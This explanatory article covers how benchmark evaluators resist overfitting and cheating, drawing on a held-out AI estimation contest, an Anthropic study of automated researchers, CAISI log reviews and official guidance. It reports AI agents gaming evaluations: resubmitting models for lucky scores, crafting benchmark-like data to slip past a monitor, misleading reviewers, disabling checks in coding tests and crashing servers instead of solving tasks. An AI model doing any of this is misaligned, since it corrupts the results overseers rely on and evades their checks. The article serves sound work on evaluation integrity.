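
### Fresh instances in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center, which is not the organisation behind ARC Prize, chose a task for which new test items take almost no resources to make. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes its contest, run with the competition platform AIcrowd, which uses small neural networks with random weights. Contestants receive a network's weights and write a program that predicts the average activation of its neurons. The aim is to beat the obvious method, running the network on many sample inputs, with a similar amount of computation. The organisers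 can make a new test item by drawing another set of random weights.

During the first phase, each submission ran on 50 public and 50 private networks, but contestants saw detailed results only for the public ones. A write-up by skye_nygaard (2026), for example, names the networks on which the program did best and worst, and notes that the private results would stay hidden until the second phase closed.

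In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the contestant marius_binner noticed that a rival's program used varying amounts of computation on the public networks but exactly the same amount on every private one. This is very unlikely to be chance. The program may have recognised the public networks and treated them differently.

AIcrowd replied that such tricks would not win prizes. After each phase, every team can choose up to two submissions, which AIcrowd re-runs on new networks made from secret random seeds. Only those results decide the prizes. AIcrowd also said it would use statistical analysis to choose the number of networks, so that the test could separate closely matched programs. Stored answers for the public networks don't help a program in the re-run. Entering two programs instead of one slightly raises a team's chance of a lucky result, but far less than choosing the best of hundreds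 would.

Because contestants can't adapt to the final networks, the organisers could give plenty of feedback earlier on. They allowed 50 submissions per team per day in the first phase and 10 in the second.

Testing on fresh networks won't reveal that a program works only on one type of network, because AIcrowd draws the new networks from the same distribution. The second phase would reveal some of that specialisation, since its networks are four times as wide and half as deep. The organisers made that change to help methods that had been at a disadvantage in the first phase, not to detect specialisation.

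The re-run also depends on the software that counts each program's computation. Contestants reported faults in this software, and AIcrowd planned to fix them and re-score the affected submissions before teams chose their final entries. AIcrowd also tightened the rules on code. In the second phase, automated checks examine every submission, and a person reviews any case that those checks and a further AI-assisted check can't settle. The first-phase re-runs were still in progress when the second phase opened, so AIcrowd's announcement doesn't show how far scores fell on fresh networks.

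To win a prize, contestants have to release their code, so others can look for tricks that the organisers missed. ARC Prize goes further and requires contestants to publish their solutions before they receive official private scores, so they can't use those scores to improve a program before making it public. Few companies would accept that condition for a commercial model.

### Reading the transcripts

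Agents leave a written record of what they tried, and often why, so an evaluator can check it for cheating. Anthropic did this in August 2026, after its earlier experiment in which agents extracted labels from a scoring server. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. For each kind, the agents saw scores on three to five benchmarks but never the test questions. A separate held-out benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

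One AI monitor read each method's code before training began and rejected any that used benchmark data. After the runs, another searched the transcripts, and Opus 4.8 reviewed each case it flagged. Of 1,601 methods, the researchers counted 39, or 2.4%, as cheating. Some fell into more than one category:

- In 26 cases, the agent submitted the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
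- In 10 cases, it created training data that copied the format of a benchmark while trying to get past the monitor.
- In 8 cases, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules.

Only one of these methods, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard. None became a method the study reported as its best.

The transcripts showed intentions that scores alone would not have shown, especially in the last two categories, but the review depended on agents writing those intentions down. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to appear in its reasoning, and warns that this might not be true of future models. The same model did the research and judged the transcripts, so it could have missed tricks that it didn't recognise as cheating.

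Transcript review also can't remove the effect of luck from an honest search. Submitting many slightly different models counts as research, but it favours lucky scores, as does submitting one model several times, which counts as cheating. The researchers acknowledge that their best result for each behaviour was the highest of roughly 150 and therefore biased upwards.

The hidden benchmark dealt with that problem better. On all ten behaviours, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose one method for further tests, then tested it with Petri, a tool that audits models through simulated conversations. Petri's results gave a fairer picture of the chosen method because the researchers hadn't used them to select it.

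CAISI has searched its own past evaluations in a similar way. NIST reports that agents looked up answers to cybersecurity challenges online and switched off checks in coding tests. On one set of tasks, agents were supposed to exploit a particular software flaw but instead crashed the server with a flood of traffic or a similar attack. In at least 4.8% of the logs for those tasks, the agent succeeded by cheating, compared with between 0.1% and 0.3% for each kind of cheating on two other benchmarks.

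CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, then narrowing the criteria by hand. CAISI combines the verdicts of several AI models and tells the models the intended solution, which made them better at spotting shortcuts.

However, giving a reviewing model the solution creates another risk. If the model runs on a company's servers, that company receives both the questions and the correct answers. An evaluator with a secret test would do better to run the reviewing model on its own machines, or at least apply the same zero data retention terms as for the model under test.

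### Who bears the cost

Limiting feedback deprives developers of information that would help them improve their models. Bertran's agents did as well with one bit of feedback as with full scores, but they were choosing between whole approaches. Someone repairing a chatbot wants to know whether it fails at geometry or misreads tables, and can't learn that from "not improved". Chaibub Neto and colleagues call caps and rounded scores "far from ideal" because these limits hold back participants who could otherwise find better solutions. A separate practice set can restore much of this feedback, as it does at MLCommons, but it uses up items that could have made the official score more precise.

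Small evaluators have fewer good options. With 300 items, none of the three plans gives a margin below 15 points, and an evaluator that can barely afford those items can't replace them every few months. It could test all the models it cares about on the same day, before anyone can adapt, and then publish the questions. That gives one clean comparison but leaves the evaluator without a held-out test set for next year.

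Joining a larger programme may be cheaper. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), organisations can give NIST an unpublished dataset and a task, and receive measurements of leading models in return. But NIST is accepting only a very limited number of new tests in the programme's first phase, and plans to choose them partly by how easy they are to add.

Outsiders see less whenever an evaluator protects its items, which can keep them from rechecking results when a problem is found later. SWE-bench, a public coding benchmark, publishes the logs of submissions to its leaderboard, so when someone discovered that agents could find solutions in a project's version history, outsiders could go back and work out how much this had affected the results. As a compromise, CAISI suggests that evaluators share transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and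 keep the rest as a held-out set. If the evaluator with 3,000 items published 150, the margin of the one-bit plan would grow by only about a tenth of a point. The 150 would have to be a random sample, or readers might get a misleading impression of the others.

Restrictions can also distort the results. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and limits cybersecurity tests to approved websites and software downloads. This keeps agents from looking up the answers, but the results may understate what the agents could do with full internet access.

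### What official guidance recommends

US guidance on benchmark testing is voluntary. On 30 January 2026, CAISI published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March. According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose and run benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results. CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that test, build or use AI systems, and asked which of its practices were already established and which were only emerging.

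In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, built on that draft in its guide for outside evaluators. The Network recommends keeping questions, answers or both private to reduce contamination. Its most specific advice is about overfitting that comes from the evaluator's own efforts to get the best performance out of a model. An evaluator who tries 30 prompts and reports the highest score has fitted the prompt to the test, even if the developer has never seen the test. The Network calls using the same data to make adjustments and to produce final results one of the most common and serious mistakes in this work.

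It therefore advises dividing the items into three separate sets:

- two to five items for trying things out by hand;
- 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings;
- 20–30% for the final result, which evaluators should not look at until they have finished adjusting.

On the 100-question test, the last set would have only 20 to 30 questions, and two standard errors would be about 20 points. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a large test doesn't need to use such a large share for adjustment. With 3,000 items, an evaluator could adjust its prompts on 500 and keep nearly 2,500 for the result.

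The Network also recommends that evaluators keep complete logs, record which settings they tried and rejected, and scan transcripts for cheating, checking any AI scanner against human judgement. Readers can use those records to see how much searching went into a score. The records don't limit how often a developer may test new models on the same final set, so the evaluator still has to set that limit.

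All this takes money and staff. The guide acknowledges that outside evaluators may not be able to follow all of its practices, and leaves open which ones they should prioritize.
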